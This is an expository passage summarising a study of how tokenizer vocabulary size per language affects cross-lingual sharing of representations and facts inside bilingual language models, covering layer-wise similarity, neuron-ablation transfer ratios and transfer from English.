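Replacing the tokenizer is most useful in controlled experiments. Some, described earlier, measured accuracy and robustness. In *Alignment without Transfer*, Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) measured what happens inside the models. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, some on one language and others on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, learned from text in 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages, so each language got a larger share of the vocabulary when there were fewer of them.

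The first test measured how often a sentence's activations were more similar to those of its translation than to those of any other sentence. With more vocabulary per language, this share generally rose in the first nine of the 16 layers. For English and German, it first reached 90 percent at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. A researcher who had only the model with the 419-language tokenizer might conclude that the two languages stay separate until late in the network, even though the tokenizer accounts for part of that delay. Some of the effect could come from the measurement, because it averages activations over tokens and a finely split sentence contains more fragments.

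In a second test, which doesn't average over tokens, the team switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language and measured how much this harmed the answer in a second language. They divided that harm by the harm from switching off the second language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. With the 419-language tokenizer, the ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. The two-language tokenizers raised it to 0.56 and 0.33, but Chinese showed little systematic change. Better-tokenized models also predicted text better, which explained only part of the increase. Tokenization therefore seems to change how much two languages share inside a model, not only how much they appear to share.

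The models did not learn more from English as a result. Von Rad and colleagues compared each bilingual model with one trained on the same number of tokens in the other language alone. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese, and this order was the same with all four tokenizers. Unequal tokenization therefore probably did not cause the gap between the two pairs of languages. Different scripts may have caused it, but with only two languages in each group and one training run per model, the experiment can't separate the effect of script from that of other differences between languages such as French and Arabic.
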